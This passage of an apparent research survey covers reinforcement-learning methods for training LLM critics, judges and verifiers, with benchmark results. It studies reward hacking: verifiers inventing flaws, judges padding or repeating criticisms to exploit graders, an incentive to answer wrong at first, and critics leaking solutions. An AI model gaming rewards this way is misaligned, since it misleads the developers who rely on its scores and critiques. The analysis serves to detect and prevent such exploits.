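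Li and colleagues trained judges on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human explanations. They also ran their own version of the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdict reward and overlap with human reasons | 66.3 | 67.2 |
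| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The overlap bonus added almost nothing here. This is weak evidence against it, since the original experiment used 164,000 pairs and different models, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the details. In EnGRICH, the bonus seems to account for most of the gain. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept the second attempts, the 12B judge lost 2.2 of its 2.9-point lead over the verdict reward. The bonus also cut the share of right verdicts with poor reasons from 25.8% to 17.1%. Average overlap with human explanations rose only from 15.0% to 19.4%, so even the better judge often gave different reasons from the annotators.

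### Real bugs and invented ones

Researchers graded the content of critiques before verdict rewards became common. To train CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 code critic, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of each program from 1 to 7 on whether each critique found the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, included nitpicks, or invented faults. They also rated overall quality, and the team used those ratings for RLHF.

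The inserted bug gave the raters something definite to look for. Without a known bug, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on programs without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because these disagreements made the reward model less accurate.

A critic that makes more claims has more chances to find the real bug, but also to report a false one. McAleese and colleagues adjusted this trade-off by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest total score, which was its reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it flagged. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that found more real bugs and reported more false ones. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and included fewer false ones.

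The team also trained classifiers to predict only whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics found the bug about 54% of the time. A model trained to give verdicts can therefore miss bugs that a similar model can explain.

The same problem of invented flaws later arose in critiques of mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to match experts' scores for proofs, which were 0, 0.5 or 1. They realised that the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. Experts therefore graded some of the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the stated flaws existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's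 grade. The critiques' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier graded the critiques in both training and evaluation, so the real improvement may be smaller. Unlike EnGRICH's checklist, though, this method checks every flaw the verifier reports.

CriticGPT's direct successor is the code reviewer that Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, built at OpenAI. The reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. With GPT-5, this access led to more critical bugs found and fewer false alarms. The developers want it to comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

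P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If the bug would waste only five minutes, the comment saves no time even if it's correct.

The developers accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because people stop reading its comments if it raises too many false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. For a model that grades code during training, Trębacz and colleagues instead prioritize catching as many errors as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

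### The case for grading only verdicts

In one 7B training run by Wang, Wang and colleagues, computing the reward from verdicts alone took 2 seconds per step, while grading the reasons as well took 113. The team avoided much of the delay by grading some critiques while the judge was still writing others, but each step still took 26% longer overall.

A verdict reward is also harder to dispute, because a program can check whether the verdict matches the label, though the label itself may be wrong. Grading reasons usually requires another language model. Wang, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, and its grades differed from 7 of their 49 hand labels.

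The judge can also learn to exploit the grader. When the team rewarded only the share of human arguments that the judge found, it learned to list far too many criticisms. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, until the team instructed the grader to check for repetition.

Finally, a verdict reward leaves the judge free to reason in its own way. Grading against a reference critique could penalize a judge for finding a real fault the annotator missed. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is small in practice, because strong models mostly give the same reasons as the references. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled those references and also did the grading. It found unsound reasons behind only 5.6% of its own correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, so some of the agreement may reflect Gemini's own tendencies. Developers can also preserve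 some of the judge's freedom by grading only the final critique and not the reasoning before it.

### The case for grading reasons too

People and models read critiques to act on them, so a wrong explanation can mislead them even when the verdict is right. If a critique correctly says that a program has a bug but wrongly says that the loop skips the last element, a programmer may rewrite a working loop and leave the real bug in place.

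The soundness of a judge's reasons may affect the policy it trains, even if nobody reads them. Lai and colleagues trained policies with two judges that scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. The higher-scoring judge had unsound reasons for 59% of its right verdicts, compared with 40% for the other. The policy trained with the higher-scoring judge earned more and more reward while its benchmark scores collapsed, whereas the other policy kept improving. Across all the judges they tested, the correlation between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the policy's later performance was only 0.37, but it rose to 0.95 when they counted only right verdicts with sound reasons. They tested only a handful of judges, several of them their own, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two correlations is large.

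Rewarding only the reasons doesn't work either. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried it, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. They got better results by multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for verdicts. A 14B judge trained this way reached 79.1% accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, compared with 70.0% when trained with the verdict reward alone.

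None of these rewards tests whether the reasons led to the verdict, so the prejudiced critic from the start of this section could earn full marks under all of them. But if someone will use the critic's text, it matters most that the reasons are true, and checking this seems worth the extra grading work. Where the policy can revise its answer and a program can test the result, a revision reward provides another check on the critique's content.

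## Training a critic by rewarding better revisions

With a revision reward, the policy answers a question, the critic writes a critique, and the policy reads the critique and answers again. A program or a judge model scores the second answer, and the critic receives that score as its reward. Training updates only the critic's weights. Suppose a critic correctly rejects the faulty largest-number program but wrongly blames the loop. The bug remains after the revision, so the critic receives 0, whereas a verdict reward would have given it full credit.

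### An early version with GPT-3

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a critic of about 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size, which they left unchanged. The critic first learned to imitate existing critiques and then trained with PPO. Its reward was the similarity between GPT-3's revised answer and a reference answer. For summaries and plans for everyday tasks, a program measured the overlap in wording. For putting words in alphabetical order, the reward was

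1 − (word edits needed to reach the correct list) / (length of the longer list)

so a revised list that leaves out one of four words scores 0.75.

GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists perfectly without help, but only 38.9% after reading critiques from a critic trained by imitation alone. The researchers had made that critic's training examples by corrupting correct lists, and the resulting errors did not necessarily resemble GPT-3's own. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 66.1%. But GPT-3 reached 65.9% when the researchers replaced the critique with "Improve the answer", so the training had mostly stopped the critiques from making answers worse. With accurate critiques, GPT-3 reached 75.9%.

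### CTRL and critiques of code

In CTRL, the method that Xie and colleagues developed for programs, the critic and the policy both start as the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model. Training maximises

J(θ) = E[R(y)], with c drawn from Q_θ(c | x, y′) and y drawn from π(y | x, y′, c)

Here x is the problem, y′ is the first program from the policy π, c is the critique from the critic Q_θ, and y is the revised program. The reward R(y) is 1 if y passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, but the reward depends only on the revised program.

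An untrained critic rarely writes a critique that turns a failing program into a working one, so reinforcement learning would begin with very few rewards. Xie and colleagues therefore start by running the first program and putting a hint based on the test results in the critic's prompt. If the program fails some tests, the hint gives an input, the expected output and the actual output. If it crashes, the hint gives the error, and if it fails every test, the hint recommends starting over. The critic writes its critique without mentioning the hint. The researchers then remove the hint and fine-tune the critic to produce the same critique from the problem and program alone.

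This supervised stage improved the critic's verdicts but not the final programs. The verdict score, an average of F1 for passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point to the verdict score but greatly improved the revisions.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, which uses a value function to predict how well the revised program will do. This is hard to predict because the worth of a critique depends on all its parts together, and because both the critic's writing and the policy's revision involve chance. The value function's estimates were noisy and training was unstable, so they switched to GRPO, with eight critiques of each program. Some noise remains because each critique gets only one revision, so a critique that leads to a working program half the time will still earn nothing the other half.

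The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the policy. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs spoiled | Solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| Untrained (self-critique) | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Untrained, sees test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 |
| Supervised stage only | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
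| CTRL, one round | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| CTRL, three rounds | 8.12 | 0.85 | 15.15 |
| CTRL, five rounds | 9.21 | 0.85 | 16.24 |

After one round, CTRL's critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them. Much of its advantage over the supervised critic came from spoiling fewer correct programs. Only 7.88% of the first programs were correct, and the supervised critic spoiled 3.03% of all programs, or 38% of the correct ones. CTRL spoiled 11% of the correct ones. But the test set has only 165 problems, so CTRL's rise from 7.88% to 11.76% amounts to about six more solved problems.

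The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model that wasn't used in the critic's training. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the CodeContests problems alone, 23.03% after one round with CTRL and 25.45% after five. Acting as its own critic, it reached 20.97% after one round and was back at 20.61% after five. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, CTRL helped less than the same Qwen critic did before any critic training. GPT-4o went from 32.32% to 33.39% after one round with CTRL, and to 35.36% with the untrained critic.

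CTRL also made programs slower. On LiveCodeBench with Qwen as the policy, the share of programs that timed out rose from 10.54% to 16.61%, compared with 8.93% when GPT-4o was the critic. CTRL still solved the most problems. Xie and colleagues attribute the timeouts to more comprehensive programs, but another possible cause appears in one of their sample critiques, which recommends replacing a fast scan of a string with nested loops over every possible substring. Such brute force is easier to get right, so it is more likely to earn the reward when the training tests are small enough to finish in time.

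### Repairing more than it spoils

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with two probabilities. Let a be the chance that a correct answer stays correct after a round, and b the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If pₙ is the share of correct answers after n rounds, then

pₙ₊₁ = a·pₙ + b·(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a policy starts with 10% of its answers correct, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. After one round, 9% of all answers are still correct and another 27% have become correct, for a total of 36%. The next two rounds bring the total to 51.6% and 61%. The total levels off at b / (1 − a + b), or 75%, where each round spoils as many answers as it repairs.

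With a weaker critic, for which a is 0.7 and b is 0.15, the limit is 33%. This critic helps a policy that starts at 10% but harms one that starts at 60%, which drops to 48% after one round. Xie and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Five rounds with the untrained Qwen critic raised Qwen's score from 7.88% to 9.21% on CodeContests but lowered it from 77.83% to 76.03% on MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks.

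The model overestimates the results of later rounds because it holds a and b constant. CTRL's first round on CodeContests corresponds to a = 0.89 and b = 0.05. With those values, the model predicts that the policy will reach 17.8% after three rounds and 22% after five, but the measured results are 15.15% and 16.24%. The easiest repairs probably happen first, which leaves harder problems for later rounds. Revision also stops once the critic judges a program correct, even if it is wrong.

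### Verdicts first, advice second

A critic can earn a lot of revision reward without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried three revision rewards in *Critique-RL*, with a 3B Qwen model as the critic on GSM8K's school-level word problems.

- The first reward was 1 for a correct revision and 0 otherwise.
- Another was the change in correctness between the first answer and the revision. For critiques of the same answer, this differs from the first reward only by a constant.
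- The last was 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 for a wrong revision.

With the first two rewards, the critic protected right answers but repaired few wrong ones. With the third, it repaired more wrong answers but spoiled no fewer right ones. In every case, it got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other kind. This fits what the rewards favour. The policy already solved about two thirds of the problems, so advice to keep the answer was usually safe. When a repair is rewarded five times as much as a preserved answer, encouraging changes makes more sense.

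Critique-RL therefore starts with a verdict reward alone, and the policy writes no revisions at this stage. In the second stage, the critic's reward is

(1 if the revision is correct) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is correct)

where β₁ sets the weight of the verdict. A penalty also discourages the critic from drifting away from the model that the first stage produced. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the policy beforehand on 12,000 example revisions so that it would follow critiques.

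On the competition problems in MATH, the 3B policy solved 36.9% alone, 46.1% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 48.6% with one trained by Critique-RL. The critics differed more in verdict accuracy, which was 69.3% for CTRL's method and 82.8% for Critique-RL. The ablation results below show the policy's accuracy after revision, with the critic's verdict accuracy in brackets. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

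| Training of the 3B critic | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6 (82.8) | 56.7 (69.9) |
| No first stage | 47.6 (79.7) | 53.9 (66.5) |
| No second stage | 45.9 (78.7) | 54.7 (68.2) |
| Second stage without the verdict reward and drift penalty | 47.3 (77.7) | 53.5 (61.6) |

Removing the first stage lowers the MATH score by only one point, while removing the verdict reward and drift penalty from the second stage lowers it by 1.3. So keeping the verdict reward in the second stage seems to matter about as much as starting with it. The differences look larger on AQuA, but its test set has 254 problems, so a three-point difference is fewer than eight problems.

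In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards with the amount of training held fixed. They trained a 14B Qwen critic for 600 steps with a verdict reward, then continued either with the same reward or with a revision reward added. On the 2025 AIME, the policy solved 14.4% of problems alone, 19.6% with the critic trained only with the verdict reward, and 21.2% with the critic trained with both. The verdict reward alone thus produced about three quarters of the total improvement. For a stronger critic and policy, based on a DeepSeek-R1 model, adding the revision reward changed the scores on three benchmarks by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points.

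The verdict matters so much partly because the policy in these tests revises only answers that the critic rejects, so an accurate verdict protects correct answers regardless of the rest of the critique. Verdict training also takes much less compute. Tang and colleagues sample eight critiques of each answer and eight revisions for each critique, so the revision reward requires 64 extra solutions for every answer in a batch of 128.

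Verdict accuracy can still be misleading. A critic that Tang and colleagues trained by imitation gave the right verdict 80.6% of the time, yet it raised the policy's score only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Because so few of the policy's initial answers were correct, a critic that rejected everything would be right about 86% of the time. The imitation critic also tended to make vague suggestions or restate the problem, which gave the policy little it could use to revise its answers.

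### Revisions that no test can check

For chat replies and summaries, a judge model can compare the revision with the original. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison in a method called RCO. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the policy writes five revisions for each critique. A 72B Qwen model compares each revision with the original answer in both orders, giving 1 if it prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. A critique's utility, U, is the average of its ten scores.

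RCO collects all the critiques, revisions and scores before training starts, so it does not need GRPO. It trains the critic to make each critique more or less likely by a specific amount, using the squared error

½ × [log(p_new / p_old) − U/β + log Z]²

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the critique before and after training. Z is the average of e^(U/β) over the four critiques, and β, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the critic may move. Suppose the four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. Then log Z is about 7.77, and the error is zero when the best critique is 3.4 times as likely as before, the next is about half as likely and the last two are one sixteenth as likely. Unlike a method that only ranks critiques, this one takes account of how much better one critique is than another.

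Yu and colleagues compared RCO with a critic trained with DPO on a judge model's preferences between critiques. Both critics started from an 8B Llama model. Across five policies, average accuracy on GSM8K was 42.1% before revision, 54.4% when the policies revised without a critique, 60.8% with the DPO critic, and 71.0% with RCO. This is good evidence that RCO did more than raise its judge's ratings, because accuracy was measured against known answers.

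The critiques people preferred did not always lead to the best revisions. On only 40 question-answering examples, human evaluators preferred the DPO critic's critiques to RCO's by 40% to 32.5%, but preferred the revisions that followed RCO's critiques by 47.5% to 37.5%. Evaluators also agreed with one another more often about revisions (77% on average) than about critiques (61%), so revisions may provide more reliable labels, even when both have to be judged.

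### Talking a policy out of a right answer

A policy can also learn when to resist criticism. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, train the answering model instead of a critic. The policy answers a science question, receives a stock message that disputes the answer, asks for a check or agrees with it, and then answers again. The message contains no information about the solution. The reward depends on both answers:

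| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers the reward by 1.6 compared with keeping it right, while correcting a wrong answer raises it by 1.1 compared with leaving it wrong. In the reward that made Critique-RL's critic aggressive, the corresponding differences were 0.2 and 1. A similar table could be used to train a critic by rewarding it for the effect of its own critiques.

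ReCrit's weights also create an incentive to get the first answer wrong, because a corrected answer earns more reward than one that was right from the start. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by training mainly on the second answer. First-answer accuracy rose from 45.3% to 46.6% for their 9B model and fell from 39.2% to 37.9% for the 4B model.

On average across three science benchmarks, the untrained 9B model corrected 2.78% of its answers after criticism and spoiled 2.68%. Rewarding only the final answer raised both figures, to 3.89% and 3.72%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Training with the four-way reward, its weights and extra emphasis on the second answer raised corrections to 8.11% and lowered spoiled answers to 1.68%.

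Xu and colleagues then added a separately trained model that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks the final one. Repairs rose to 13.54% and spoiled answers to 4.58%. The full system spoils more right answers than the untrained model did, but it is more accurate overall, at 55.6% compared with 45.4%. The version without the extra model is better for someone who mainly wants to avoid spoiling right answers.

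### When the critic writes out the solution

A critic can earn a revision reward most directly by solving the problem and putting the solution in the critique. For the largest-number program, it could write a complete working function, which the policy would only have to copy. The reward would be 1, the same as for a clear explanation of the bug. Training could then make the critic better at solving problems without making it better at finding faults.

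CTRL prompts the critic not to provide direct solutions, but the reward does not penalize them, and Xie and colleagues do not measure how often the critic provides them anyway. Their sample critiques contain no replacement programs, but one lays out a different algorithm in five steps. That is useful advice but also most of the solution, so there is no sharp line between giving advice and giving the solution.

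The GPT-4o results are some evidence that the critic does more than supply solutions. Before training, the critic's base model, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved far fewer CodeContests problems than GPT-4o, so copying the critic's solutions should not have helped GPT-4o much. But the gain after one round was only about four problems, and training may have made the critic better at programming. A more direct test would be to have the trained critic solve the problems itself and compare its score with the policy's score after revision.

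Leakage is a more serious problem when a critic can see the reference answer or the hidden tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 of the environments used to train an agent gave it some form of the reference answer, often through feedback text. One coding environment returned the name and status of each hidden test after every failed submission. CTRL's critic sees test results only while it writes examples for the supervised stage, so it has no hidden answer to pass on during reinforcement learning.

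Developers can use simple rules to filter leaked solutions out of the training data before reinforcement learning, as Tang and colleagues do. Developers can also penalise leakage in the reward. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) does this for a model that rewrites questions so that another model can solve them more easily. A judge model measures how predictable the correct answer is before and after the rewrite, and the reward falls if predictability rises by more than a set factor.

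The same penalty would be harder to apply to a critic, because a good critique should make the correct answer more likely. A critique that raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 50% may have explained the mistake well, while one that raises it to 99% may have stated the answer or addressed a mistake that was easy to fix. The measure is even weaker for code, since many different programs can be correct.

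Whether leakage matters depends on the purpose of the critic. A user who only wants a working program may be happy to get it from either the critic or the policy. But if the critic is meant to help people check a policy that solves problems better than the critic does, solutions dictated by the critic are of little use.

### When the policy cannot use a good critique

A critique can identify the exact fault and still earn no reward if the policy fails to fix it. Akyürek and colleagues found that only the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could use critiques to revise its answers. Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they paired untrained critics and policies of different sizes and let the critics see test results. With a 32B critic, a 32B policy solved 50% more CodeContests problems than it did alone, while a 7B policy solved 11% fewer. Each policy seems to have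 solved only about ten problems alone, so the 11% drop may be a single problem.

If the policy fails after every critique, the critic has nothing to learn from. If the policy can follow only very explicit instructions, training encourages leakage, because the critic gets a higher reward for spelling out the fix. Some adaptation to the policy is desirable, since good advice should suit its reader. But a critique may get a low reward because of the policy's limits, even when everything in it is true.

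Tang and colleagues' reward reduces this problem by paying for the verdict separately. If the first answer is wrong, the critic earns

(1 if its verdict is "incorrect") + (share of the eight revisions that are correct, if its verdict is "incorrect")

A critic that rejects a wrong answer earns 1 even if every revision fails, and 1.375 if three of the eight succeed. One that accepts the wrong answer earns 0. Using eight revisions makes the reward less dependent on luck. But when every revision fails, a critique that names the real fault earns no more than one that invents a fault. The verdict reward therefore keeps the critic's judgement from getting worse but doesn't teach it to explain what is wrong.

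A strong policy can cause the opposite error by fixing its answer despite a bad critique, which then earns full reward. Comparing several critiques of the same answer removes some of this undeserved reward, because the policy will often succeed after the others too. To measure how much a critic adds, researchers also need to let the policy try again without one, as Yu and colleagues did. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) did the same for agents and found that attempts guided by a critic improved more than plain retries.

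## How practice at judging affects a model's own answers

A developer can also reward a model for judging and then use the same model to answer questions. If practice at judging improves the answers, critique training is useful even when nobody reads the critiques. This improvement is plausible because finding the bug in the largest-number program and avoiding it both require considering what happens to a list of negative numbers.

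### Swapping coding problems for judgements

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that already reasons at length before answering, on about 23,000 programming problems, with a random 20% converted into judging exercises.

For an ordinary problem, the model writes a program, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. For a judging exercise, it reads a problem and a program, reasons about them, ends with T or F, and gets a reward of 1 or 0 for that verdict. GRPO updates the same weights on both kinds of exercise, using a group of eight attempts at each one. Early in training, the team multiplied the judging reward by 0.8 so that it wouldn't dominate. Since each group contains only one kind of exercise, GRPO's scaling should cancel out the multiplier.

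A program counts as correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests. This keeps good programs from being marked wrong when they run out of time on a slow test, but it also means that some programs with real bugs count as correct. Problems have at most 30 tests, and a program with 30 tests can fail five and still count as correct. If only three of the 30 tests used lists of negative numbers, the faulty largest-number program would be labeled correct, and a judge that found its bug would get no reward.

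The programs in the judging exercises came from Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model that doesn't reason before answering. It solves 32% of these problems, while Qwen3-4B solves 44%, so the policy wasn't simply learning from a model that was better at programming.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores with different shares of judging exercises. Every trained version used the same total number of exercises, so the 0% version is ordinary reinforcement learning. EvalPlus contains short functions, BigCodeBench contains tasks that use software libraries, and Aider-Polyglot covers several programming languages.

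| Share of judging exercises | EvalPlus | BigCodeBench, full | BigCodeBench, hard | Aider-Polyglot | LiveCodeBench v5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.2 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| 0% | 84.9 | 40.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| 50% | 86.5 | 42.4 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 85.2 | 41.6 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 56.6 | 44.5 |

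On LiveCodeBench v5, the model trained on the 20% mixture scored 4.8 points above the untrained model and 2.4 above ordinary reinforcement learning. That score is probably slightly inflated, because the team also used LiveCodeBench v5 to choose which saved version of the model to keep. On the other four tests, the mixture led ordinary training by an average of 1.2 points. An 8B model showed a similar pattern, averaging 48.0 untrained, 49.8 after ordinary training and 51.5 with the mixture. *$V_1$* (2026) also reports better first attempts at programming problems when a model learns to compare pairs of its own solutions alongside ordinary training.

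The more surprising result concerns logic puzzles, which involve no programming or judging. Qwen3-4B did best with the mixture on all four tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which included arithmetic with dates and times and puzzles about who lives in which house. It averaged 52.8% with the mixture, compared with 48.8% after ordinary training and 46.7% untrained.

Training on judgements alone did worse than ordinary training and slightly worse than no training. Ruan and colleagues suggest that it biases the model towards evaluating programs when it should be writing them. But the loss comes from only two columns of the results table. Compared with ordinary training, judgements alone did as well on LiveCodeBench and slightly better on EvalPlus and the full BigCodeBench. The gap on the hard part of BigCodeBench is eight problems out of 148. This is weak evidence that practice at judging makes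 a model worse at programming, but it gives no reason to drop ordinary problems from training.

Learning to judge helped the model write programs, but it also did little to help it choose among them afterwards. The trained 4B model wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, judged each one 64 times and submitted the one with the most favourable verdicts, but its score didn't improve.

### Learning from preferences about images

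Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a model on nothing but judgements and got a better result. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, and used 40,000 examples that each contain an image, a question and two answers. The labels, from people or a GPT model, give the better answer or call a tie. The original data also included explanations written by GPT, but the team removed them so that the model would have to find its own reasons. The reward was

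0.9 × (1 if the verdict matches the label) + 0.1 × (1 if the output follows the format)

The format requires the model to reason in a marked section and then put its verdict in a box.

The average over 24 benchmarks rose 3.1 points, or 5.7%, from 54.28 to 57.38. The untrained model's listed scores average 54.04, so the gain may be slightly larger. The average leaves out two tests of computer use and web browsing, where scores also rose a little. It includes two tests of judging, where improvement is unsurprising. On the other 22 tests, which measure answering, the average rose from 53.4 to 56.4.

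The gains were smaller with other starting models. Two versions of MiMo-VL, a stronger model that had already learned to reason about images, gained roughly one point each on the same 22 tests. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gained 1.2 points on 20 tests, with just over half of the gain coming from two tests. More training isn't always better. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering improved along with judging for about 200 steps, peaked around step 350 and then began to decline.

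LLaVA-Critic-R1, unlike Critique-Coder, could choose well among its own answers. It wrote 128 answers to each question, then compared them in pairs and kept the winners until one remained. On five benchmarks, this raised its average score from 54.9% to 64.0%. Taking the most common answer gave 58.3%, and having the untrained Qwen model choose gave 59.4%. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. LLaVA-Critic-R1 was trained on 40,000 judging examples and Critique-Coder on only about 4,600, and comparing two answers may be easier than deciding whether one program is correct.

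### Whether judging alone is enough

Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about training on judgements alone comes from how they calculate their averages. Wang and colleagues compare their model with ThinkLite-VL-7B, which started from the same Qwen model and trained on 70,000 questions with known answers. Their model leads by 57.4 to 56.8 when the average includes the judging tests, but trails by 56.4 to 56.7 when it doesn't. So in both studies, a model trained only to judge is slightly worse at answering questions than one trained only to answer them.

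The two judges differ more when each is compared with its untrained model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained three points, while Qwen3-4B lost 0.3. Qwen3-4B had already learned to reason at length, and even ordinary reinforcement learning raised its average by only 0.9 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had more to gain from any practice at reasoning. The required output may matter too. A verdict on two answers about an image is about as short as the answer to a typical image question, but a verdict on a program is very different from a program. This mismatch would explain the drop on the hard part of BigCodeBench but not the good result on LiveCodeBench, where the model also has to write whole programs.

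Another comparison comes from mathematics, where answers are short but the reasoning is long. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 models solve problems, marked the solutions against the known answers, and then rewarded the models only for judging those solutions correctly. Each batch had equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The table compares these models with models rewarded only for solving problems, with all scores in percent.

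| Model | Rewarded for | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 53.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 20.2 |
| 1.5B | Judging | 54.6 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 21.7 |
| 3B | Solving | 59.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| 3B | Judging | 65.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 29.5 |
| 7B | Solving | 70.9 | 16.3 | 18.1 | 38.9 |
| 7B | Judging | 74.7 | 19.4 | 11.7 | 38.4 |

Models trained only to judge answers did about as well as models trained to solve problems. But neither kind of training changed the smallest model's scores much. Its majority-vote score on MATH-500 was 52.2% untrained, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

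Practice at solving did less to improve judging. When the 1.5B model judged another model's solutions, practice at judging raised its accuracy from 46% to 62%, while practice at solving left it at 46%. Practice at solving lowered the 3B model's accuracy by nearly five points. The 7B model was an exception, gaining 4.4 points from practice at solving and 5.0 from practice at judging. On tasks with images, practice at answering lowered ThinkLite-VL's average on the two judging tests from 61.3 to 57.2.

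Developers can train a model on both answers and judgements, but the order seems to matter. Mixing the two worked for Critique-Coder, whereas LLaVA-Critic-R1 scored 55.5 when trained on a mix of its two datasets, worse than with either alone. It scored highest, at 57.5, when trained on answers first and judgements afterwards. Chen and colleagues alternated between phases of solving and judging, which raised the 7B average from 38.9% to 40.3%. Mixing the two in every step lowered it to 37.2%. Some researchers also train models to judge before training them as agents.

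### Possible reasons for the gains

**Output format.** A judge learns to reason first and put its verdict where a program can find it, and that habit alone can raise a test score. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested four 7B models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Standard scoring programs showed an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests in other subjects, but many of these programs looked for the answer in a box, where the untrained models often didn't put it. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also recognised answers in ordinary sentences, the gain shrank to 4.0 points, so format accounted for 82% of the apparent improvement. Format accounted for almost none of the improvement in a 32B model trained by another method, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked.

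Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model on the same 40,000 examples but rewarding it only for format. The averages below cover the 22 tests that measure answering.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 53.4 |
| Untrained, told to reason first | 53.7 |
| Rewarded only for the format | 54.0 |
| Rewarded for judging and the format | 56.4 |

Format explains about 0.6 of the three points. The rest depends on rewarding correct verdicts.

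Format also can't explain much of Critique-Coder's lead in programming, because the benchmarks score programs by running them. Format could have contributed to the gains on logic puzzles, since the judging exercises taught the model to end with a clearly marked conclusion. Applying Lyu's method to the existing outputs could test this without further training.

**General practice at reasoning.** Perhaps any reward that makes a model reason would help, whether or not it concerns judging. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One proposed cause is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%.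 *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the untrained model handles the chat template badly, and that much of the apparent gain disappears if it answers without the template.

This makes the mathematics results harder to interpret. The 3B and 7B judges beat the solvers on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, which predate Qwen2.5, but lost to them on the 2025 AIME, which came out later. Judging practice may have helped the models recall familiar problems more than solve new ones. The evidence is thin, because the AIME is a small test and the same judges also lost on the 2023 AMC, which predates Qwen2.5 too. Recall is also less of a concern for the instruction-tuned models in this experiment, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from meaningless rewards.

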